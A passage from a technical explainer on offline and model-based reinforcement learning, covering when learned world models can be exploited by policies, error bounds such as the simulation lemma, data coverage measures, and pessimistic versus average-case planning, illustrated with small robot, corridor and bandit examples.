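Most algorithms train stationary policies, which have fixed action probabilities in each state, and a coin-flip mix is usually not stationary. The main theorem uses a different argument to cover stationary policies. It shows that a learned model is also exploitable, unless it is trivial or equivalent to reality, on any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own.

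The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At every point, the real return and the predicted return each have a gradient, the direction in which that return rises fastest. Suppose the robot has two adjustable probabilities, the real gradient is (1, 0) and the predicted gradient is (1, 2). A small step in the direction (−1, 1) lowers the real return at a rate of 1 and raises the predicted return at a rate of −1 + 2 = 1. The policies before and after the step form a reversed pair. Some step produces such a pair whenever the two gradients point in different directions.

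Exploitation is impossible only if the gradients of the two returns point the same way throughout the open set. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the models must then be equivalent. A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so gradients that point the same way throughout a small region do so everywhere. The two returns then always rise and fall together, so they rank all policies alike.

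Many natural sets of policies contain an open set, including all stationary policies, all nearly deterministic ones and all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best. Restricting training to good policies therefore doesn't remove the reversed rankings, but it does limit how much return they can lose. If every policy in the set has a return within 0.5 of the best, choosing any of them loses at most 0.5.

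The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that an algorithm will find one. Skalse and colleagues give the same warning about their own result. To see what happens in practice, Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per robot for another 500 steps inside a fixed model. Reversed rankings appeared at rates of 30 and 20 per cent. One policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, however, predicted returns also fell, but by less than real returns. The predictions mostly failed to reflect the damage, a failure that the broader definition covers but the usual one doesn't.

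### Finite sets of policies

A designer might hope to be safe by choosing from a short list of policies instead of an open set, which contains infinitely many. Skalse and colleagues give this hope some support for reward functions. They prove that on a finite set of policies, under mild conditions, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for instance by turning a preference into a tie.

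Bhamidipaty and colleagues show by counterexample that learned models come with no such guarantee. In their example, a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a left and a right button. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the first room, and the right button does so in the second. One policy always presses the rewarded button, one never does, and one always presses left. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, their expected returns are 10, 0 and between 0.5 and 9.5, respectively, wherever the buttons send the robot. Every possible model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, which rules out a model that ranks them differently but harmlessly.

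None of the models in the counterexample is exploitable, and a robot with a completely wrong model would still pick the best policy, so the counterexample is not evidence that finite policy sets are dangerous. The wall example is better evidence of danger, because a set of two policies is enough for a reversal there. Whether a finite set is safe depends on its policies and on the model, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave the exact conditions as an open question.

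### How far a prediction can be off

Some reversals cost almost nothing. To limit their cost, one needs a limit on the prediction errors behind them, which the *simulation lemma* provides. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use as their starting point, and with known rewards between 0 and 1, it becomes:

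|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

Here δ is the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the share of probability it puts on the wrong next states. The *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Yu and colleagues trace the gap between predicted and real return to the model's errors at individual steps. They consider a robot that follows the model for its first j steps and the real environment afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected return only through the model's error at that step, and adding up these changes over all steps gives the whole gap. About h steps matter, and an error at any of them can affect the rewards of about h later ones, so the bound on the gap grows with the square of the horizon.

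With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 for γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. For γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of a possible 100, which is nearly useless. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the way the older proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the share that is still correct instead, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, and obtain a smaller bound:

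B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

This gives 0.83 for γ = 0.9 and about 50 for γ = 0.99. No smaller bound can hold for every environment. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step in a room and stays there forever, while the model predicts a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving to a room with no reward. The predicted return is then too low by exactly B.

### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this bound to set aside small reversals. They call a model *ε-exploitable* if the set contains two policies for which both gaps are larger than ε:

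J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε

In the wall example, the real gap is 9 and the predicted gap is 1, so the model is ε-exploitable for every ε below 1.

For a real lead of more than ε to become a predicted deficit of more than ε, the prediction errors for the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so this cannot happen if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the *safe horizon*:

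H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the effective horizon h is no longer than H, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10, which is within this limit, but 0.95 gives a horizon of 20, which is not. A rougher rule, that h should be below √(ε/δ), gives a limit of 10.

The requirement is stricter than it looks. Rewards in the four-room building go up to 10, so ε = 1 allows reversals of 10 points, more than the robot could ever lose. To rule out reversals of more than 1 point with γ = 0.9, the designer needs ε = 0.1, which requires δ to be at most about 0.0011. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, one completely false prediction, such as the push through the wall, raises δ to 1 and reduces the safe horizon to 1 + ε, barely more than one step.

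ε also doesn't cap the real loss. With B = ε = 1, the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that is 0.05 better in the model but 1.9 worse in reality, because the predicted gap is too small for the theorem to apply. An agent that picks the policy with the higher prediction can lose up to 2B.

Actual reversals are often much smaller than the bound allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculated them for two wrong models of a three-state environment with γ = 0.9. The model with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. The model with δ = 0.64 had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. The model with the larger maximum error was less harmful because the damage depends on where the errors fall as well as on their size.

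### What follows for a state restriction

Bhamidipaty and colleagues discuss MOReL and MOPO only as related work and prove nothing about policies that keep to offline data. The consequences for restricting a policy to the states its data covers are therefore an inference from their theorems.

A state restriction may not remove every reversed ranking. The open-set theorem does not apply directly to a rule that bans some actions outright, because an open set must include policies that give every action some probability. But deleting the banned actions leaves a smaller environment, and the theorem should apply there if the robot's remaining choices still affect its return.

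Suppose the recordings of the building cover every room and every move, but two doors sometimes stick. The door from A to B opens on 90 per cent of attempts and the door from A to C on 88 per cent, while the model, trained on limited data, estimates 87 and 91 per cent. A robot that keeps trying until its door opens has a real return of 8.90 through B and 8.88 through C, but the predicted returns are 8.87 and 8.91. The robot therefore chooses the door to C, and its real return is 0.02 lower than it would have been through B, even though the data cover every move it makes.

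The restriction can do much more to limit the size of the loss. The proof of the safe horizon applies the error bound only to the two policies it compares, so the model's errors in places neither policy reaches don't matter. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this explicit with a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model. If the robot never enters corridor E in the learned model, false predictions about E add nothing to the gap.

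Suppose the model is within 1 per cent of the truth for every covered move and completely wrong everywhere else. For the set of all policies, δ is 1, and with ε = 1 the safe horizon is 2. For policies that make only covered moves, δ is 0.01 and the safe horizon is 11. With γ = 0.9, only the restricted set of policies has a guarantee. Lobel and Parr's argument about the best policy in a model also applies to this set, so the permitted policy with the highest predicted return is at most 2B, or 1.65, worse than the best permitted policy, where the largest possible return is 10.

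This protection depends on the model being accurate for the actions the policy takes, and staying in covered states does not ensure that. A rule that checks only the rooms allows the false push through the wall, and the safe horizon becomes much shorter. A state-action restriction forbids the push. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the distribution of the recorded data, which a designer can estimate offline, but adds a term for how far the new policy diverges from the one that collected the data. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the policy can take unrecorded actions, even in covered states.

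Another option is to repair the model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trains it on judgments about which of two imagined moves is more realistic, mostly in regions where the model is uncertain. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 judgments raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, though the judgments came from a program that knew the true maze rather than from people. One completely wrong prediction among the remaining 2.8 per cent still keeps δ at 1, so the improvement does not lengthen the safe horizon for an unrestricted policy.

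A policy may also leave the covered region by chance. The bound in *MOReL* therefore depends on both the model's error for known state-action pairs and how soon the policy meets an unknown one. Kearns and Singh had already used an artificial state like HALT for such exits in 2002, with a reward of zero instead of a penalty. If rewards are never negative, a policy's predicted return can then exceed its real one only slightly.

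The altered model can still make a policy look much worse than it is. Suppose corridor E is the only way from B to the charger in D, and a spare battery in A is worth 2 to a robot starting in B. The corridor route is really worth 9, but the altered model values it at 0, so the robot goes to the battery and receives 7 points less. This is also a reversed ranking under Bhamidipaty and colleagues' definition. More accurate predictions inside the data cannot correct it, because the altered model assigns zero value to everything beyond the data's boundary.

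## What is proved about the price when the best policy leaves the data

A state restriction limits how much return a policy can lose through a model's errors, but it can also rule out a better route. Several theorems bound the return lost by missing that route. The bound depends on how much of the best policy's path the data covers, so the theorems start from a measure of coverage.

### How well a dataset covers a policy

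The *concentrability coefficient* compares how often a policy makes each move with how often that move appears in the data. For a policy π it is:

C(π) = max over s and a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the share of recorded moves that take action a in state s, and d(s, a) is the share of the policy's moves that do so, with a move at step t weighted by γᵗ.

Suppose the robot starts in A and takes the best route, down to C and then right into D. The two moves have weights of 1 and 0.9, so their shares are 0.53 and 0.47. In a dataset of 1,000 moves, 100 go down from A and 50 go right from C. The ratios are 0.53/0.10 = 5.3 and 0.47/0.05 = 9.5. The coefficient is always the largest ratio, here 9.5, which belongs to the move with the least data relative to how much the policy uses it. A coefficient of 1 means that the dataset has exactly the policy's own mix of moves, as it would if an expert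 using that policy had recorded it.

The best route goes down from A, but the robot's two original recordings never show that move. This one missing move makes the coefficient infinite, even though the recordings include every room on the route. If the formula used rooms instead of moves, the result would be only 1.6. The coefficient therefore fits a state-action restriction. A learner under a state restriction can do better than one would expect from the coefficient if it can predict where an unrecorded action leads.

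Older theory required the data to cover all policies, and used the largest coefficient of any policy. If each of the twelve moves makes up a twelfth of the data, that coefficient is 12, because a policy can always make the same move, such as pushing against the wall in A. This requirement is unrealistic in larger environments. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable by some policy, so the coefficient grows with the number of positions even if the data is uniform.

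*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the data cover one good policy. This condition, called *single-policy coverage*, is much easier to meet than coverage of all policies. If half the recorded moves go down from A and half go right from C, the best route has a coefficient of 1.05, but the all-policy coefficient is infinite because ten moves are missing from the data.

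### The guarantee for pessimistic learning

A learner can choose badly even when the data covers the best policy well. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this with a single choice between actions. To put numbers on their example, suppose the robot faces 51 buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.25. The data contains 950 presses of the best button and one press of each of the others. The best button's coefficient is therefore 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is nearly perfect coverage. But at least one of the other 50 presses almost certainly gave 1, so a learner that picks the highest recorded average will choose a button worth half as much as the best one.

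Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem *spurious correlation* in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. For a policy fixed in advance, chance errors in the estimates tend to cancel. But a learner picks its policy using the same data that produced the errors, so it favours actions whose recorded outcomes were good by chance.

Pessimism removes the problem by subtracting from each estimate a penalty U(s, a) at least as large as the estimate's error. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, which is about 0.08 for the good button and 2.4 for each of the others. The good button then scores 0.42 and no other button scores more than −1.4, so the learner chooses the good button.

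The same idea works for tasks with many steps. Let U(s, a) be an upper limit on the error of one value update that holds for all states and actions at once with, say, 95 per cent probability. The learner subtracts U in every update and follows the policy π̂ with the highest resulting values. V̂ is the learner's estimate of the starting state's value.

After the subtraction, no update can be higher than the true one, so V̂ cannot exceed the real return of π̂. Now take any other policy π. At each step along its path, the learner's update can be too low by at most 2U, one U for the possible error and another for the penalty. The learner always uses the best action's value, which is at least as high as the value of the action π would take. Adding up the shortfalls along the path of π gives:

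J(π̂) ≥ V̂ ≥ J(π) − 2 · (expected sum of γᵗ · U(sₜ, aₜ) along π)

Jin and colleagues prove this for tasks with a fixed number of steps when π is the best policy. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the discounted form. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a similar inequality for any comparison policy.

The inequality J(π̂) ≥ V̂ means that the learned policy performs at least as well as estimated. The subtracted sum is how much return the learner may give up for that guarantee, and it grows with the time π spends where there is little data.

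Suppose the route through C is worth 9 and its discounted uncertainties add up to 0.4. The learned policy is then worth at least 8.2. If the uncertainties add up to 4 instead, this route guarantees a return of only 1. A familiar route worth 6, with a total uncertainty of 0.3, then gives a better guarantee, 5.4. The learner may still find the route worth 9, but under the theorem its return could fall short of 9 by up to 3.6. Uncertainty elsewhere in the building does not affect these figures, because the sum includes only the moves that π makes.

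For environments with a limited number of states, Rashidinejad and colleagues express the price through the concentrability coefficient. With N recorded moves and S states, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss relative to the best policy is at most:

√(S · C / ((1 − γ)⁵ · N))

If C rises from 2 to 8, the learner needs four times as much data for the same bound. If C is infinite, no amount of data makes the bound useful. A better algorithm could not remove this dependence, because Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a worst-case loss that grows with √(S(C − 1)/N). But an infinite C can exaggerate the problem. They note that the analysis can set aside a few uncovered moves, with an added loss that depends on how often the best policy makes them.

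They also show that no single level of strictness suits every dataset. In a choice like the one between the buttons, a very large penalty makes the learner pick the most frequent action, and a very small one makes it pick the action with the highest average. When the best action makes up two thirds of the data, picking the most frequent action is almost always right, and only a very strict penalty can match it. When the best action makes up a sixth of the data, the same penalty causes a loss that grows with the penalty. The learner does not know which case it is in. This result applies to problems with one state. With several states but still only one decision, the usual penalty is close to optimal for every value of C.

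### How soon the best policy leaves

In the guarantee in *MOReL*, T is the step at which the best policy first makes an unknown move, and R is the largest reward in absolute size. If the penalty in the HALT state is also R per step, the learned policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most the sum of an allowance for imperfect planning, an allowance for errors about the starting state, and two further terms:

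4γR · α / (1 − γ)² + 2R / (1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

Here α is the model's largest error on known moves. The exit term, on the right, comes from the largest possible difference in value between HALT and the real environment beyond the boundary. HALT is worth −R/(1 − γ) and the real environment is worth at most R/(1 − γ), so the difference is at most 2R/(1 − γ). This is discounted by γᵀ because the exit lies T steps in the future.

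With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, and the exit term takes these values:

| First unknown move at step | γᵀ | Exit term | Share of the full range of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 180.9 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 73.2 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 1.3 | 0.7% |

If the best policy leaves the data at step 10, the result guarantees almost nothing. If it leaves at step 500, the exit term is almost zero, but only because discounting gives almost no weight to rewards after that step. A designer who cares about what happens after step 500 would choose a γ closer to 1, which would make the exit term larger.

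More recordings of the same moves reduce only the errors inside the known region, so they do not shrink the exit term. At γ = 0.99, a model error of 1 per cent makes the α term 396, almost twice the full range of returns. The error has to fall to 0.05 per cent before the term drops to about 20. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that collected the data. Fang and colleagues derive a bound for their energy-based method that likewise separates errors inside the data from the risk of cutting a rollout short.

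Because the exit term counts only the first exit, a policy that crosses one unknown spot at step 10 and returns at once gets the same weak guarantee as one that never returns. A bound based on accumulated uncertainty can be much tighter. If U is 5 for that one crossing and negligible elsewhere, the bound on the loss is 2 × 0.904 × 5 ≈ 9, compared with 181. But a U of 5 is valid only if something is known about what lies outside the data. Otherwise, U has to allow for the best and worst possible outcomes there.

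### Two buildings with the same recordings

Suppose the recordings show the route from A through C to the charger, worth 9, but none of them goes through the door on the left of A. In one building, that door leads to room F and a reward of 50, while in another it leads to a stairwell and a reward of −50. The episode ends in either place. The buildings are otherwise identical, so they produce identical data.

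A learner that receives the same data in both buildings must produce the same policy in both. If this policy takes the unrecorded door with probability p and otherwise goes to the charger, it loses 41(1 − p) compared with the best policy in the building with room F, and 59p in the one with the stairwell. Lowering one loss raises the other, and they are equal at p = 0.41, where both are about 24.2. No learner can therefore guarantee a smaller loss in both buildings, even with a million more recordings of the route to the charger.

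A pessimistic learner sets p to 0. It accepts a loss of 41 in the building with room F in exchange for a certain return of 9 in both buildings. The learner with p = 0.41 has a smaller worst-case loss, but its expected return in the building with the stairwell is −15.2. Pessimism therefore maximizes the guaranteed return rather than minimizing the worst-case loss. Maximizing the guaranteed return is often the right aim in a hospital, but usually not in a simulated game, where a fall does no harm.

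*MOReL* contains a general version of the argument. In a chain of states, the data covers only one action in each of three states. Relabelling the unseen actions changes where they lead without changing the data, so for every learner there is a version of the chain in which its guesses keep failing. The resulting lower limit on the loss matches the algorithm's guarantee up to constants and a logarithmic factor, provided the best policy spends little time outside the data. In the worst case, then, no offline method can do much better than *MOReL*.

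### Assumptions that reach beyond the data

The argument fails if an added assumption lets the learner rule out one of the buildings.

Smoothness is one such assumption. Suppose the recordings reach the doorway of F, where the value is 30, and the designer knows that value changes by at most 5 per metre. A spot two metres inside the room then has a value between 20 and 40, which is more than the 9 from the charger and rules out the stairwell. *MOReL* can use such knowledge, since it treats an unrecorded move as known if the designer can guarantee the model's accuracy there. The conclusion depends on the smoothness assumption, which fails at the top of a staircase.

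Knowing an environment's structure can reduce uncertainty even about moves far from any in the data. Jin and colleagues study *linear* environments, in which a short list of known features of each move determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next states through weighted sums. The data then has to cover the features, but not every combination of them. Suppose the features are the slope of the floor and the weight of the load. The robot has made 99 trips up slopes without a load and 99 trips with a load on flat floors, but has never carried a load up a slope. The two recorded kinds of trip have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new one has (0.7, 0.7). Up to a common factor, their formula gives an uncertainty of 0.100 for each recorded kind and 0.099 for the new one. Without the loaded trips on flat floors, the new trip's uncertainty would be 0.70.

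This depends on the environment being linear. If only the value function is linear, the data can cover every feature and still not identify the best policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Amortila and colleagues that this can happen with only two states and unlimited data.

A third possibility is to use a prior, a judgment of how likely each building is. If the building with room F has probability q, the unrecorded door is worth 100q − 50 on average, which exceeds 9 when q is above 0.59. A learner with a well-founded prior of 0.8 should therefore take the door. It will do well on average over many buildings, but it has no guarantee for the building it is in.

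### When full coverage is still not enough

Even if the data covers everything, a learner may need an impractical amount of it. If there are few states, the learner can visit each one many times and work out the best policy. When there are too many states for that, it has to generalize, usually by choosing from a set of candidate value functions.

Foster and colleagues proved that good coverage and a good set of candidates are not enough to make this feasible. Their construction has two actions, two candidate value functions and an all-policy coefficient of at most 16, and every policy's true value function is one of the two candidates. Yet any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible return in at least one of the environments. Because S can be arbitrarily large, no fixed amount of data is enough for all such problems. Restricting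 the policy to covered states does not help, because the data already covers every state a policy can reach.

The difficulty comes from *over-coverage*, where the dataset also includes states no policy can reach. Che's example is a cleaning robot whose data includes recordings of it sitting on a shelf it could never reach by itself. The learner cannot identify these recordings as irrelevant. In the construction by Foster and colleagues, data from unreachable states creates false patterns across reachable and unreachable states, so the learner cannot reliably infer how the environment works.

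Foster and colleagues show that using only data that some policy could have collected is not sufficient either, because such data can still put a lot of weight on states that are very unlikely at other times in the task. The required number of samples is then at least, up to a constant, the smallest of roughly S^(1/3), 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where C is the permitted all-policy coefficient. This bound is weaker when coverage is good, because C is then small. The second quantity is 4 when C = 64 and about a million when C = 640.

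Data made up of whole trajectories can remove the obstacle. Che reports that Tkachuk and colleagues showed this in 2024 for data that covers all policies, in tasks where every policy's value function is linear in d known features. For H steps and a permitted loss of ε, the number of trajectories needed grows with C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε². Theorists count this as tractable because it does not depend on the number of states. With C = 2, H = 10, d = 5 and ε = 1, however, it comes to a hundred billion trajectories before constants and logarithms.

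The results for single-policy coverage are more mixed. It is enough in the linear environments of Jin and colleagues. Che also reports a result by Golowich and Moitra (2024) that it is enough under two conditions weaker than full linearity, namely that rewards are fixed and linear in the features, and that updating any candidate value function yields another candidate. Adding one more candidate to the set can break the second condition. Jia and colleagues (2024) proved that single-policy coverage is not enough when only one policy's value function is guaranteed to be among the candidates. Che suspects that it is enough when the data consists of whole trajectories that cover one good policy and the candidates include every policy's value function, but lists this case as open.

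Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, extend single-policy coverage to tasks with limits on safety or resources. To check these limits during training, many algorithms evaluate intermediate policies, some of which leave the data even if the final policy does not. Ko and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the recorded moves until they resemble those of a good policy. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, and within ε of meeting the limits, from a number of samples that grows with 1/ε². They assume that the candidate functions include the value function of every policy and the correct weights for an optimal one.

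Those weights are the ratios d(s, a)/μ(s, a) from the definition of concentrability. They exist only if every move of the optimal policy appears in the data, so the method cannot reach a goal like room F, which is never visited in the recordings.

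## Small environments where both effects can be calculated

The bounds in the last two sections hold across many environments, so they give little information about any single one. In a very small environment, we can calculate exactly how much a state restriction helps when a prediction is wrong and how much it hurts when the prediction is right.

### A corridor with an unrecorded end

The following invented example is a corridor with ten states, numbered 0 to 9. A delivery robot starts in state 0 and moves one state at a time. The recordings cover states 0 to 6. State 6 has a charger. As the robot enters that state, it can either dock, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or drive past for no reward. A learned model predicts a reward of 10 for entering state 9, where the episode also ends. All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

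The robot docks on its sixth move, so docking is worth 0.9⁵ × 1 = 0.59. The robot would reach state 9 on its ninth move, for a predicted value of 0.9⁸ × 10 = 4.30. An agent that relies on the model drives past the charger, while one under a strict state restriction docks.

If the prediction is right, the restriction lowers the return by about 3.7. If state 9 is instead the top of a staircase, with a reward of −10, driving on is worth −4.30, and the restriction raises the return by about 4.9. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, driving on is worth 4.30 × (2p − 1) on average. This equals 0.59, the return under the restriction, at p ≈ 0.57, so the restriction gives the higher average return when p is lower than that.

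The threshold depends heavily on what a wrong prediction leads to:

| Real reward in state 9 if the prediction is wrong | Saved by the restriction | The restriction pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (an empty room) | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| −10 | 4.9 | 0.57 |
| −50 | 22.1 | 0.86 |
| −100 | 43.6 | 0.92 |

If a model is right four times in five, driving on is justified in the first two rows but not in the last two.

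### What a penalty assumes

An uncertainty penalty seems more flexible than a ban. Suppose the agent subtracts λ for each of the three moves into uncovered states. Discounted to the start, the penalties total (0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷ + 0.9⁸) × λ = 1.44λ, so driving on is worth 4.30 − 1.44λ. The robot docks when λ exceeds about 2.58, because driving on is then worth less than 0.59.

The recordings are the same whether state 9 holds the reward or the staircase, so the model, its uncertainty and the penalty are the same too. With λ = 3 the robot docks in both corridors and gets 0.59. With λ = 2 it drives on in both, gaining 4.30 where state 9 holds the reward and losing 4.30 where it holds the staircase. As with the two buildings that produced identical recordings, no setting makes the robot drive on only where it should.

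Choosing λ therefore amounts to guessing p. The penalised value of driving on equals its average value when 1.44λ = 8.61 × (1 − p), or λ = 5.98 × (1 − p). A penalty of 1 corresponds to a 17 per cent chance that the prediction is wrong, and a penalty of 2.58 to a 43 per cent chance. Above 5.98, the agent values driving on less than falling for certain. If a wrong prediction meant only an empty room, a penalty of 1 would correspond to a 33 per cent chance of error. A designer who tunes λ in one building and reuses it in another may be assuming a different chance of error without knowing it.

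### A maze with its goal inside the data

Hepburn and colleagues compared the state restriction with the state-action restriction in a maze, a 10 by 10 grid with walls. Each move carries a small penalty, and reaching a star earns a large reward. With four recorded trajectories, the state restriction led to the star from all 57 recorded cells, and the state-action restriction from only 11. Imitating the recordings does as well as the state-action restriction because the recordings show only one action in most cells.

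The star is in a recorded cell, so the maze shows what the robot gains when a designer replaces a state-action restriction with a looser state restriction. The maze can't measure what the robot loses under the state restriction, because no unrecorded cell holds a better goal. A shorter route through unrecorded cells wouldn't change the result, since the comparison counts only whether the robot arrives.

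The maze also leaves out model error. Hepburn and colleagues gave the algorithm each cell's neighbours, whereas StaCQ has to estimate which states are reachable.

### Planning for the worst case or for the average

In the corridor, the right choice depends on p, which the data doesn't reveal. A designer must decide how to choose between several models that all fit the recordings. Worst-case planning picks the policy with the best guaranteed return:

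maximize over π: the minimum of J(π, m) over all plausible models m

Average-case planning, also called Bayesian, gives each model a probability and picks the policy with the best expected return:

maximize over π: the average of J(π, m) over all plausible models m

The corridor has two plausible models. A worst-case planner always docks, because docking guarantees a return of 0.59 and driving on could return −4.30. It docks even when the favorable model has probability p = 0.99 and driving on would return 4.22 on average. An average-case planner drives on whenever p is above 0.57.

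A strict state-action restriction is an extreme form of worst-case planning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* proves that an agent which updates its values using only recorded actions in effect plans for a world where every unrecorded action earns the lowest possible reward forever. If that reward is −10, the first step past the charger is worth −100, or −53 discounted to the start. The staircase, the worse of the two real possibilities, is worth −4.30.

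Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, make the case for planning for "the worst possible world". They start from an asymmetry between two kinds of error. If f(x) is the true value of an option x, f̂(x) is its estimate and x* is the best option, then choosing the option with the highest estimate loses at most:

min over x of [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

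The first term is small if at least one good option has an estimate that isn't much too low, so underestimating a good option does little harm when another good one is available. The second term is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high, so a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice.

The asymmetry is mild when only one option is uncovered, as in the corridor. Overestimating the staircase by 8.6 loses 4.9, compared with 3.7 for underestimating the good end by the same amount. With many poorly known options, as in the example with 51 buttons, at least one large overestimate is almost certain. Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic tasks are like the button example, since most policies are bad and the data contains little information about most of them.

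They also calculate what more pessimism buys. Let μ(π) be an upper limit on the error in a policy's estimated value, and let α run from 0 for no penalty to 1 for a full one. With high probability, the loss is at most:

min over π of [shortfall of π + (1 + α) · μ(π)] + (1 − α) · (largest μ of any policy)

Suppose the best policy has an uncertainty of 1 and the most uncertain policy has an uncertainty of 20. The bound is 1 + 20 = 21 without a penalty and 2 with a full penalty. The second value is twice the best policy's uncertainty, as in the guarantee by Jin and colleagues. Because the bound never rises as the penalty weight α increases, it doesn't support the claim by Buckman and colleagues that the best α generally lies between the extremes, though that can be true of actual returns.

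### When the robot can turn back

So far the robot has chosen a plan at the start and kept to it. Average-case planning is more useful when the robot can react to what it finds.

Suppose the robot can see from state 8 whether state 9 holds a reward or a staircase. If it sees a staircase, it returns to the charger and docks on its tenth move, for a value of 0.9⁹ = 0.39. Driving on is now worth 4.30p + 0.39 × (1 − p), which exceeds the 0.59 from docking at once when p is above about 0.05. Without any new recordings, this threshold is down from 0.57. A worst-case planner still docks at once, because the worst outcome of driving on is worth 0.39, less than 0.59.

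Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, show how large this advantage can be. Their robot starts in the middle of a chain that extends n states in each direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the exit is at one end. No recording reached either end, so each is equally likely to be the exit. A robot that remembers where it has been walks to one end and, if there is no exit, walks to the other. This takes either n or 3n steps, so its average return is −2n.

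A policy without memory must act with the same probabilities whenever it is in a given state. If it always goes right, it never leaves when the exit is on the left, so it has to wander at random. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no such policy has an average return above −n²/2. For n = 100, the robot with memory scores −200, and the best one without memory scores −5,000 or less. The paper doesn't discuss a strict state restriction, but it would do worse still, because the data covers neither end and the robot would never leave.

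Their second example has four doors, one of which is unlocked. The robot sees an image showing which one, but may misread it. A policy without memory that picks a wrong door keeps pushing it until time runs out. Pessimism can make this worse. Suppose one value network assigns a value of 8 to the right-hand door and 0 to the upper door, another does the reverse, and both assign 3 to standing still. Each door has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0 for either door and 3 for standing still. The robot therefore stands still, and because nothing changes, it never moves. Ghosh and colleagues saw their pessimistic agent get stuck this way before trying any door, and it did worse than an agent using only one of the networks.

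In all these cases a wrong attempt only wastes time. In the original corridor, the robot discovers the staircase by falling down it, so memory can help only in later episodes. Ni and colleagues propose scoring agents on their total return over several episodes in the same environment, with memory carried over. Over ten episodes, a robot that tries state 9 loses 4.9 once if the staircase is there and gains 3.7 in each episode if the reward is there. Trying therefore raises the expected total return when p is above about 0.12. But this calculation assumes that the robot still works after a fall, so it doesn't apply when the wrong action kills a patient.

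### A bandit with one recorded arm

A *bandit* is a repeated choice between options, called arms. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses a two-armed bandit to compare the two kinds of planning. The first arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains ten recordings of 100 pulls, all of the first arm, so it has no information about the second.

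An ensemble of reward models trained on these 1,000 pulls gave similar estimates for the first arm and widely different ones for the second, where the estimated uncertainty was about ten times as large. One agent was trained to maximize average return across the ensemble. Others were trained the same way, but with λ times the uncertainty subtracted from each reward.

A large enough λ always keeps an agent on the first arm. Suppose the uncertainties are 0.03 for the first arm and 0.3 for the second, and the most favourable model predicts that the second arm always gives a reward of 1. With the penalty, the second arm is worth at most 1 − 0.3λ, against 0.5 − 0.03λ for the first. Once λ exceeds 1.85, the first arm is better under every model in the ensemble, so the agent sees no benefit in trying the second. It therefore never finds out whether the penalty was a mistake.

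Without a penalty, some models predict that the second arm is better and others that it is worse. An agent whose choices depend on earlier results can pull the second arm a few times and then keep the better arm. Ni and colleagues state the general rule that such an agent explores when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action.

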